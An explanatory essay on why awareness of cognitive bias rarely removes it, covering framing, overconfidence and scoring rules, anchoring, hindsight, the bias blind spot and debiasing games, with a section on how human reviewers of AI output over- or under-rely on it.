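# Why awareness of bias rarely fixes it, and what that implies for AI oversight

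## What debiasing is and how its success is measured

Debiasing is any attempt to reduce a bias in judgment. A bias here is a systematic error that pushes judgments in the same direction. For example, people stay too close to the first number they hear, or change their choice when someone rewords the options. Psychologists have tested remedies since the 1970s. *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (Soll, Milkman and Payne, 2015) divides them into those that change the person, through teaching, rules of thumb or habits of thought, and those that change the question, the display or the procedure.

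The easiest remedy is to tell people about the bias, but people who can define a bias still show it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave a classic problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs. A disease threatens 800 lives. One programme saves 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, but the outcomes were the same. A second scenario, about a nuclear accident, had the same structure. In whichever scenario they saw first, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. People with graduate degrees in other subjects shifted about as much, from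 83% to 43%. Of the philosophers, 62% said they already knew about framing effects, as this bias is called, and 13% claimed expertise. Neither group was detectably less swayed by the wording, though comparisons among the philosophers had less statistical power and could have missed a modest advantage.

One objection is that this is not a bias. Mandel argued in 2014 that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case the switch makes sense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second scenario each person read, but answers there shifted towards the choices people had made under the opposite wording. They concede that some other rational reading may exist. Calling an answer biased requires a standard for the right answer, and that standard is open to dispute.

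### Bias, scatter and ignorance

Not every wrong judgment is a biased one. Take a manager who estimates how long repairs will take. If the estimates come out two days short nearly every time, they are biased. If they are two days short on one job and two days long on the next, the average is fine and the trouble is random scatter. Both count towards the total:

average squared error = bias² + variance

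Averaging many independent estimates reduces the variance but not the bias, while adding two days to every estimate can reduce the bias but doesn't change the variance. Soll and colleagues extend "debiasing" to include techniques that reduce inconsistency in judgment. That is reasonable in a practical guide, but it makes evidence harder to interpret, since a technique can improve accuracy without reducing the bias.

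Soll and colleagues distinguish ignorance from bias. They do not count giving people new facts as debiasing, because people may already be doing their best with the facts they have. For example, American retirees can start drawing Social Security at any age from 62 to 70, and they get larger payments if they wait. Showing them a chart of income over time under each choice does count as debiasing, even though it requires some new calculation, because it helps them use information they already have.

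A person may also not know the relevant rule. Someone deciding whether to invest in a relative's start-up should combine the appeal of the pitch with the base rate, the share of such ventures that succeed. Bayes's rule does this by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. If one venture in ten succeeds, the prior odds of success are 1 to 9. A pitch three times as common among successes as among failures raises them to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. An investor who doesn't know the rule may need only a lesson, but another lesson would teach nothing new to one who knows it and still judges by the pitch alone, which is the philosophers' problem.

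### Three meanings of overconfidence

Researchers have used "overconfidence" for three different things, which Moore and Healy (2008) separate in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right, but got three, *overestimates* her performance. A student who thinks she had the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, *overplaces* herself. People who state too narrow a range are *overprecise*. When researchers ask people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain some quantity, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true figure less than half the time. According to Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, people know that their knowledge has gaps but don't know how to allow for them.

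These errors need not go together. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores and yet believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks they underestimate their scores and believe they did better. Moore and Healy can explain this without vanity. After a quiz a person has only a rough impression of how it went, so a sensible estimate lies between that impression and what she expected beforehand:

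estimated score = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression, with w between 0 and 1

Suppose a test-taker expected to get five out of ten questions right, and she gives that expectation a weight of one third when she estimates her score afterwards. If her impression of how she did is accurate, she will estimate three when she got two right, and seven when she got eight right. A study with only hard questions will therefore find overestimation even among people who reason well. An intervention that lowers everyone's confidence will look effective in such a study, but on easy questions it will make people underestimate their scores even more.

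In many experiments, participants answer questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and say how confident they are in each answer. In this format, overestimation and overprecision are the same thing. The format also naturally suits a language model that attaches a confidence to each answer.

### Scoring a statement of confidence

If someone answers ten questions, says she is 90% sure of each, and gets seven right, how good her confidence estimates were depends on the measure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models, gives the usual measures. In these, q is the stated confidence and a is the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

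*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. It is perfect when, at every level of confidence,

P(a = 1 | q) = q

so that 70% of the answers at 70% confidence are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch. One sorts the N answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size nₖ:

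ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Her ten answers form one group, so her ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. An underconfident person could have the same ECE because the absolute value drops the direction of the error, so a study of bias also needs the signed gap. It needs more than ten answers too, because a perfectly calibrated person who answers ten questions at 90% confidence would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

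*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(q for right > q for wrong) + ½ P(q for right = q for wrong)

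A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Hers is 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σᵢ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total, and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, and her score is 0.25.

If she lowers her confidence in all ten statements to 70%, each right answer scores 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49. Her average score improves to 0.21 and her calibration is perfect, but her ratings still don't show which three answers to look up again. Another person with the same ten answers might instead say 80% for the seven right ones and 40% for the three wrong ones.

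| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 80% on the seven right, 40% on the three wrong | 0.26 | 1 | 0.076 |

The last person is the worst calibrated but by far the most useful. Weather forecasters know that a forecast can also be well calibrated without being very useful. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) observes that a forecast that repeats the historical record for the date is calibrated by construction but often lacks sharpness, which is the degree to which a forecast concentrates probability on particular outcomes.

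A *proper scoring rule* is one under which reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. If S is a penalty and the answer is right with probability p, the condition is

E[S(p, a)] ≤ E[S(q, a)] for every q

Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their inequality is reversed; they call a rule *strictly* proper if no other report does as well as the true one. The Brier score is strictly proper because its expected value, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), is smallest only at q = p. The absolute difference |q − a| is not proper, though it looks just as natural. Under that rule, the person in the example would have an expected penalty of 0.42 if she reported 70%, 0.34 at 90% and 0.30 at 100%, so she would do best by claiming certainty about everything. Forecasting sites choose proper rules. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one, according to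 *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

### What a successful intervention has to achieve

Debiasing has to move judgments in the right direction and by the right amount. If the person in the example had dropped to 50% instead of 70%, her Brier score would have been 0.25 again, and she would have been underconfident instead of overconfident. A report that confidence fell is therefore not enough to show that judgments improved.

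Debiasing also has to avoid making good judgments worse. Suppose she answers ten easy questions at 90% confidence and gets nine right. She is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09, and lowering her confidence by twenty points here too would worsen it to 0.13. Soll and colleagues similarly argue that methods that nudge everyone the same way suit some situations, but where people's needs differ, a method has to improve how they decide without steering them toward a particular outcome.

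Two further measures are retention, whether the effect lasts, and transfer, whether it appears on tasks or in settings unlike the training. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed studies of both in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*. For retention, they required a measurement at least two weeks after the intervention, which they admit is not very long for practical purposes. For transfer, they required changed behaviour outside the training context, in realistic conditions, measured without the participants' knowledge. They classed better answers on similar test items as only "near transfer" and excluded studies that measured nothing more. This standard is strict, and an intervention that fails it might still suit a job made up of near-identical decisions. But someone who trains on quiz items and then checks medical summaries for a living needs far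 transfer.

### Reviewing AI output

A reviewer, meaning a person who checks AI output before anyone uses it, can go wrong in two ways.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

These are the usual definitions, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts an older typology by Parasuraman and Riley, in which over-reliance is "misuse" and under-reliance is "disuse". One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without the checking that would have revealed an error.

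The table omits what the reviewer would have decided without the AI's advice. A person who accepts a right answer may have recognised that it was right or may already have had the same answer in mind. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments, 20 of which therefore collected a first answer before showing the AI's advice. The cases where the two disagree are the informative ones, because they show how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who start out right reject wrong advice.

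Error counts can mislead as well, since a reviewer can catch more errors just by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory separates skill from strictness. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, F the share of right outputs that she rejects, and z the function that converts a proportion into standard normal units. The formulas, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, apply to AI-assisted decisions, are

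sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means a better eye for errors. A higher c means that she wants more evidence before she rejects anything.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong. She rejects 10 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about 0.6. Then she becomes stricter and rejects 15 wrong ones and 21 right ones. Her d′ is still about 1.3, but c has fallen to roughly zero. She catches 5 more errors but rejects 13 more right outputs, so her correct decisions fall from 82 to 74. This is an improvement only if a missed error does more than 2.6 times the harm of a needless rejection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule that the best threshold depends on how common errors are and on the value of each outcome. Benk and Miller warn that accuracy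 alone can conceal such a change, because two reviewers with equal accuracy can make quite different errors.

The question already has legal weight for reviewers. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach their users in a form that enables human overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The philosophers, too, were aware of bias. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the compliance deadline for one large class of these systems is now December 2, 2027. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

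*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) defines oversight as effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes the choice between testing this with simple checklists that may not work and running costly experiments in every setting where people oversee AI. Testing is needed because people can fail to catch a model's errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that, on questions where human judgment mattered most, people who saw a model's answers adopted the wrong ones more often than not.

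Training itself can make language models overconfident. Damani and colleagues argue that rewarding only correct answers encourages confident guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as secure knowledge, and admitting ignorance gets no more than a mistake. A developer can add a line to the prompt telling the model that it is overconfident, and this may well lower the confidence it states. But users need to know which answers to check, so a test of that line has to report discrimination (how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) as well as average confidence.

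## Why knowing about a bias does not remove it

A warning about a bias describes people in general. To use it, someone has to work out how the bias has affected a particular judgment of her own. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke listed what this requires in 1994, and *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) restates the list. The person must be aware that the bias has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her response to adjust it. If any of these is missing, the correction fails or goes wrong.

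Wilson and Brekke also reviewed experiments in which researchers had warned people about an influence or pointed it out to them. According to the passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), awareness removed the influence in some studies, while in others people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all. Such mixed results are what one would expect if different warnings supply different items on the list.

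### What goes wrong at each step

People cannot directly observe the processes behind most of their judgments. Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, attribute this mainly to how the mind works, and less to a wish to avoid unpleasant truths. In one of their examples, joggers who have just finished a long run say a hill is steeper than they otherwise would, but they are as accurate as ever when they show its slope by tilting a board. The hill looks steep to them, and they cannot tell by looking that tiredness has changed their answer.

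Pointing out an influence can help people notice it. *The smell of bias* reports three studies with 333 students. Students who were told that the context was biasing their judgment and asked to correct for it did so in all conditions. Others were asked to correct if they felt that something might be biasing them, and they did so when the source of bias was obvious but not when it was subtle. Neither instruction specified the influence, so correcting did not necessarily make students more accurate. The AI Act's provision on awareness of automation bias is closer to the second instruction, since overseers must still notice for themselves when the bias may be affecting them.

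Some people see the influence and do not want to remove it. A juror may still believe a confession after the judge rules it inadmissible. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, cited research on simulated juries as showing that people cannot ignore such evidence. But the research blog Data Colada describes an experiment with 571 people in which a judge gave different reasons for ignoring incriminating evidence, and concludes that people use such information on purpose and can often ignore it when they want to. If so, some people fail to correct for the evidence because they disagree with the instruction to ignore it.

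People who want to be accurate may still fail. Wilson and colleagues asked 58 students who knew little about the subject to estimate how many doctors the local phone book listed. Half of them first compared the number of doctors with an arbitrary number on an adhesive note. Some students could win dinner for two by giving the most accurate answer to this question, while the others could win it on an unrelated question. The number on the note raised estimates in both groups. The researchers found no sign that the prize reduced this effect, though a study this small could have missed a modest reduction. However, the students competing on the doctor question rated themselves as less influenced by the number than other people, which the other students did not.

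Knowing the size of a bias is harder still. Suppose someone would have estimated a percentage at 50, but she first sees another person's estimate of 80 and says 65. The real pull is 15 points. If she then subtracts the pull that she believes in,

corrected answer = 65 − believed pull

remaining error = 15 − believed pull

| Believed pull | Corrected answer | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | +10 |
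| 15 | 50 | 0 |
| 25 | 40 | −10 |
| 40 | 25 | −25 |

She cannot check her correction against the 50, because she never gave that answer. If she believes her bias is between 0 and 30 points, correcting for it brings her closer to 50, but if she believes it is more than 30, she ends up further away than she started. If she has the direction wrong, she will add points when she should subtract them.

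Averages can hide this. Suppose half of a group believe the pull was zero and the other half believe it was 30. Their answers are 65 and 35, which average to the correct answer, 50. The group as a whole is no longer biased, but every member is still 15 points off. In the earlier formula for squared error, the correction has turned bias into variance without reducing the total.

Even someone who knows the size of a bias can correct for it only if she can control her response. She can easily take ten points off a score, but she can't simply decide to find a joke less funny, and it is hard to recover the doubts she had before she learned an answer.

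### Correcting by a theory of the bias

According to Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's *flexible correction model*, people have rough theories about what influences them, in which direction and by how much, and they correct their judgments according to those theories. *Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the model to jurors who try to remove an influence they consider illegitimate. A sincere and careful correction can still be wrong because the theory behind it is wrong. People who think carefully may also make no correction at all if they don't suspect that anything has influenced them.

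Context can pull judgments towards itself, which psychologists call assimilation, or push them away, which they call contrast. Psychologists had often assumed that assimilation is what naturally happens, so that correcting for a context means moving away from it. Petty and Wegener (1993), in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, examined contrast. For example, a comfortable flat can look shabby after a tour of a mansion. A visitor who suspects this should rate the flat higher, which moves her rating towards the mansion's.

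People can also overcorrect. In *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) asked 83 students to judge a person whose behaviour was both good and bad. An earlier, apparently unrelated task had brought a relevant trait to mind. Students judged the person in line with that trait unless they were reminded of the task, in which case their judgments shifted past neutral in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that the reminded students may have been correcting for the task's influence.

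*Overcorrection* describes two job candidates, one with two positive letters of recommendation and the other with two positive letters and a negative one that later turned out to be irrelevant. Although the valid evidence for both candidates was the same, participants rated the one with the discredited letter higher. When they corrected for the letter, they apparently raised their rating by more than the letter had lowered it.

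### Warnings about anchors, hindsight and beliefs

*Anchoring* is the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. In another experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked the question about doctors to 408 students, who were again chosen because they knew little about the answer. A control group saw no other number and gave an average estimate of 219. Eight groups first copied down a high ID number and compared it with the number of doctors. Seven of these groups also received a warning, and the warnings differed in timing and in how much they explained. All eight groups gave significantly higher estimates than the control group, and their estimates did not differ significantly from one another.

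The warnings did have some effect, of the kind that flexible correction predicts. Before comparing the ID number with the number of doctors, three groups read an accurate warning that large numbers raise people's estimates. Their estimates averaged 487, 539 and 501. One group read the opposite, that large numbers lower estimates, and averaged 641. The students may only have been doing what the researchers seemed to expect, though Wilson and colleagues think this unlikely because the answers were anonymous. Even the lowest of these averages was more than twice the control group's. Another group first gave estimates averaging 745, then read the warning and had a chance to revise. They lowered their estimates, but not by enough.

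None of these warnings gave the size of the bias, so the experiment does not show that a complete warning would fail. The participants were also more or less guessing. In a separate study with 116 students, an arbitrary number did not affect those who knew a lot about the United Nations when they estimated how many countries belong to it.

Fischhoff tried a fuller warning against *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who learn an answer to overestimate how likely they would have been to know it. Fischhoff asked, for example, whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. People who had not seen the correct answer, Chinese, gave it a 13% chance on average, while people who had seen it believed they would have given it 32%.

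To test the warning, Fischhoff showed 109 volunteers 27 questions of this kind with the correct answers circled, and asked them to respond as they would have without the circles. Some received only these instructions, and some were also urged to work as hard as possible. Others read a page about the bias. It included the direction of the bias and an example of its size: people who knew an answer claimed they would have given it a 60% probability, while people who did not know it gave it 50%. It also included a likely cause, a suggestion to think of reasons for the wrong answer, and a caution against overcorrecting.

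| Group | Average probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Had not seen the answers | 52.6% |
| Saw the answers, plain instructions | 62.2% |
| Saw the answers, appeal to work hard | 61.8% |
| Saw the answers, page about the bias | 63.1% |

The page covered almost everything on Wilson and Brekke's list. Its readers could have followed the example and subtracted ten points from each correct answer, which would have brought their average to 53.1%, almost exactly right. Fischhoff's explanation is that people fit a new fact into the rest of their knowledge as soon as they hear it, without noticing, and cannot easily undo this. The answer then seems obvious, so they see no need to subtract ten points.

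The design was weak because assignment was not random. The people who had not seen the answers came from an earlier experiment, and the volunteers chose their own sessions. But the people who read the page did slightly worse than the others, so there is no hint of a benefit that a better design might have confirmed.

An experiment on legal negligence had a similar result. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that 76% of the control group thought a flood was so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Among people who knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city legally negligent. Among those who were also explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias, 56% found the city negligent.

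Instructions have done somewhat better against *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, people may accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers, because the conclusion is true, even though it does not follow from the premises. In 1994, Jonathan Evans and colleagues found that instructions stressing that a conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises reduced belief bias but did not eliminate it. These instructions had an advantage over a warning about anchors because they told people what to check, so people did not have to estimate how far their beliefs had swayed them.

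### Why people miss their own bias

People who accept that a bias is common may still think it has not affected them. Emily Pronin and colleagues named this the *bias blind spot* in 2002. In one of their experiments, participants read descriptions of eight biases and three personal shortcomings, such as procrastination, and rated how far each applied to themselves and to the average American. They rated themselves as less prone than the average American to the biases, but not to the shortcomings. Pronin's explanation was that people can see themselves putting things off but cannot see a bias at work.

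Those studies were small, with 24 to 91 participants each. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of them with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by about one standard deviation, slightly more than the original 0.86. They also favoured themselves on shortcomings, by about a third of a standard deviation, which the original study was probably too small to detect. People therefore favour themselves on both, but more strongly on biases.

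The replications also tested whether people would admit to a bias just after showing it. Participants compared their own personalities with the average person's, mostly favourably, and then read that people tend to rate themselves too favourably. The researchers asked them how objective measures would compare with their own ratings. Only 21% of participants in one sample and 18% in another conceded that the objective measures would be less favourable. Chandrashekar and colleagues count the other 79% and 82% as denying the bias. That is too harsh, since some people really are better than average, but it is unlikely that four in five had rated themselves accurately or too modestly.

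Pronin and Matthew Kugler argued in 2007 that people use different evidence to judge bias in themselves and in others. Suppose a listener wonders whether a speaker's good looks have affected her opinion of the speech. She searches her thoughts, finds no trace of an effect and concludes that there was none. She can't search another listener's thoughts, so she goes by how people generally behave. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) describe the experiment behind this argument in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*. Participants reported relying more on introspection when they judged themselves, and more on general behaviour when they judged others. Wilson and Dunn's work suggests that such an influence would often leave no trace in the listener's thoughts, however honestly she searched them.

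Intelligence does not seem to help much. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that people who did better on measures of cognitive ability and reflection had slightly *larger* blind spots, and that the size of people's blind spots was generally unrelated to how biased they were on the test problems. Mandel and colleagues also found a small positive correlation between ability and blind spot size, 0.20 in each of two experiments with 1,057 people in total. In the experiment that measured bias directly, people with higher ability showed less anchoring and less belief bias. But for five of the six biases, people who thought themselves less biased than others were not detectably less biased.

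Mandel and colleagues doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. In the usual questionnaire, participants read that people in general show some bias before they rate the average person. It is reasonable for them to agree with what they have just read, but they have read nothing about themselves in particular. If this explanation is right, most people should rate the average person above the middle of the scale, and ratings of oneself should vary more. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% put the average respondent above the midpoint and 50% put themselves there. There was less support for introspection as an explanation, since participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection even when judging themselves, and their relative reliance on introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in the blind spot.

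These results are inconclusive, because someone who sincerely believes that others are biased would also rate them above the midpoint. In Pronin's 2002 paper, people rated one of their parents as about as unbiased as themselves. Introspection alone is a harder explanation to accept here, since people cannot introspect into a parent's mind. If Mandel and colleagues are right, training games that target the blind spot may be correcting people for interpreting a questionnaire sensibly.

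Even so, people do miss their own biases, and the evidence for this does not depend on their comparing themselves with an average person. Among the 408 students who estimated the number of doctors, those who said the ID number had no effect on them still gave an average estimate of 365, compared with 219 in the control group. The content and timing of the warnings changed how much students thought the ID number influenced other people, but not how much they thought it influenced them.

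The blind spot might also make people harder to train. Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a 14-item questionnaire to measure it, and 85% of the 661 people in one of their studies showed it. They then gave the questionnaire to 297 others. Some read an article that described the fundamental attribution error (the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook the situation), gave examples and explained how to correct it. The rest read an unrelated article of the same length. On nine test questions straight afterwards, people who had read about the error made it about 30% less often. The reduction was significant for people with blind-spot scores below 2.55, but not for those with higher scores. The average score in the study of 661 people was about 1.5.

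Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot may be a barrier to reducing bias, but there is another way to read their regression. People with larger blind spots made fewer attribution errors if they had read the unrelated article, while the size of the blind spot made no difference among people who had read about the error. The training may therefore have helped people with large blind spots less because they had less to correct. The evidence that people with large blind spots resist outside correction is a little better. When 178 people guessed the weights of household objects and then saw another person's guess, those with large blind spots moved 16% of the way towards it, compared with 22% for those with small ones.

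### When awareness does help

The attribution article is evidence that telling people about a bias can help. But it also explained what to do about the error, and the test came immediately and covered the same error, so the result doesn't show that the benefit would carry over to a job.

Fischhoff describes another success, a 1975 study by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard. The experimenters asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores, so that some thought they were good at it and others thought they were bad. When the experimenters revealed only that the scores were invented, people went on believing in their supposed talent or lack of it. When the experimenters also discussed why first impressions persist and how to weaken them, the false beliefs largely disappeared.

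Fischhoff's page about hindsight also explained a cause, but it failed. One likely reason is that his volunteers had learned something true, which had already become part of what they knew, and they had no record of what they had thought before. The people with invented scores could discard the scores entirely, which left them no reason to think themselves better or worse at the task than anyone else.

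In the successful cases, people could identify the specific influence on them or the specific mistake to look for, had a reason to reject it, and could reach an answer without guessing how much it had affected them. The last condition probably matters most. The people who read a job candidate's irrelevant letter knew what to disregard and why, but they had only an overall impression to adjust, and they overcorrected. The students who knew about the United Nations needed no warning because they could answer from memory. A reviewer who learns that a particular claim in a medical summary is doubtful can look it up. If she learns only that the AI system tends to overstate its findings, she has to guess how much to discount them and may correct too little or too much.

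## Courses, videos and games that teach about biases

The warnings about anchors and hindsight were short texts that didn't tell readers how biased their own answers had been, which a course can do. In 1982 Fischhoff distinguished four kinds of training, each more demanding than the last: telling people that a bias exists, telling them which way it pushes judgments, giving them feedback on their own answers, and adding coaching and strategies for avoiding the bias to that feedback. His page about hindsight offered the first two and a strategy, but no feedback. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) used the list to design their own training in *Debiasing Decisions*.

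Morewedge and colleagues cite Fischhoff's 1982 review for training's "rocky start". *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) reports that early programmes reliably improved reasoning in the area they covered, but the improvement often failed to carry over to new problems unless the training was as extensive as a statistics course or people knew they were being tested. The programmes that had worked in Fischhoff's review included intensive practice and feedback, which were among the more demanding methods on his list.

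### The average effect

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of such teaching, with 10,941 participants. Their main estimate combines 160 results from 41 of the trials and comes to g = 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39. The statistic g expresses the benefit of training in standard deviations:

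g = (average bias without training − average bias with training) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores on a 100-point test of bias have a standard deviation of 20, training lowers the average by about five points. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average trained person does better than about 60% of untrained people, with a confidence interval of 56% to 65%. The figure would be 50% if training had no effect.

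Teaching people about biases helps a little, but the true effect may be smaller than the trials suggest. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every trial as having an unclear or high "risk of bias", meaning flaws in how researchers ran or reported it. They also found some risk of publication bias, which occurs when successful trials are published more often than failures. Most of the trials measured whether students committed the bias they had just learned about. It is unclear whether students learn the lessons deeply or apply them outside the classroom.

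The average also combines good courses with bad ones. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post by members of the review team, reports that educational games did better than lectures and that teaching several biases together did better than teaching one. Training with good feedback worked well against overconfidence. *Confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes, hardly changed. If these comparisons are between different trials, as they usually are in a review, the trials may also have differed in their students or tests. The result for confirmation bias is still awkward, because the best-known successes of debiasing training are against that bias.

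### A game compared with a video

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, paid for two of those successes and chose which biases to address. Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to play a computer game for about an hour or watch a video for about half an hour. In their first experiment, the game and the video both covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the fundamental attribution error.

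The video is a good lecture. A narrator explains that mental shortcuts can lead to errors and defines the three biases. Actors commit each one in short scenes, and the narrator suggests ways to avoid the biases, such as looking for evidence against one's theory. The last two minutes review everything.

In the game, players search for a missing neighbour and clear her of a crime. On each of three levels, they make judgments from limited evidence in situations likely to trigger the biases. Experts then explain the biases and give examples from professional life. Players rate their own bias, see how biased they actually were, and do practice problems with immediate feedback before moving on.

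Some of the game's problems teach players how to test a hypothesis. In one, a cake has turned out well with margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, and the player must test whether the honey was responsible. Many people would bake another cake with honey. The game teaches players to replace the honey with sugar and keep the margarine and brown flour, because only that cake could show that the honey made no difference.

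The second experiment used a different game and video, which covered anchoring, *projection* (assuming that other people think and feel as we do) and *representativeness* (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks). In both experiments, participants took tests before the training, immediately after it, and 8 or 12 weeks later. The table shows the average reduction in their overall bias scores.

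| Training | Straight after | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

These effects are much larger than the average in the review, but the two are not comparable. Everyone in these experiments received some training, so the percentages compare people with their own earlier scores, and people may do better on a test simply because they have taken a similar one before. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues that checked for this. Some participants watched a video unrelated to biases, and they too were less biased eight weeks later than they had been right after watching it. They improved less than people who had played the games, so practice with the tests seems to account for only part of the players'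 improvement.

Comparing the games with the videos is more reliable, because both groups took the same tests. The first game had a large advantage over its video, and about half of that advantage remained after eight weeks. The second game's advantage was small from the start, and by 12 weeks it was no longer statistically significant.

The video taught people more about the biases than the game did. The researchers tested how well people could recognise the biases and tell them apart, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, video viewers' scores rose from 35 to 69 and players' from 36 to 59, although the players' own judgments improved far more. The second experiment showed the same pattern, and Rhodes and colleagues also found that a video taught definitions better than games did. Anyone who compared the courses using a final quiz on definitions would therefore have chosen the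 one that did less to reduce bias.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that players did better than video viewers because of the personal feedback and practice. That is plausible, but the games also lasted twice as long and taught rules of logic, statistics and hypothesis testing that the videos didn't cover.

They also found that the lessons spread to related problems. The first game taught three of the six forms of confirmation bias on the test, and players improved on all six. After eight weeks, players had improved at least as much on the three forms the game left out as on the three it taught. They may have learned something general, but taking the tests could also have produced some of the improvement, and without an untrained group it is hard to tell how much.

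### How long the effects last

Korteling and colleagues found only 12 studies that tested retention after at least two weeks. Eleven tested games or videos, mostly against the same six biases, so the 12 studies are more like one research programme than independent tests. None followed people for more than about three months.

Within that limit, the results are fairly good. Most of the games still had an effect at the last test, and they usually did better than the videos. But when Rhodes and colleagues retested the three most successful of five games, none beat the video after 12 weeks. In a study by Lee and colleagues, a game did no better than a slideshow lecture. The effects of each alone had shrunk after four weeks, while people who had both kept their improvement.

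Only one of the 12 studies met the reviewers' standard for transfer. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions. They were also pessimistic on theoretical grounds, arguing that biases come from the way the brain processes information and from habits that served our ancestors. This may be true of some biases, but we can't infer from it how much training can achieve, since people can learn skills they weren't born with, such as long division.

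### An unannounced test

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped found the field, thought training could at best teach people to reason carefully when something reminds them to. "Unfortunately, the world doesn’t provide cues," he said in a 2018 interview quoted in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*. Testing his view requires people who have had the training and don't know they are being tested.

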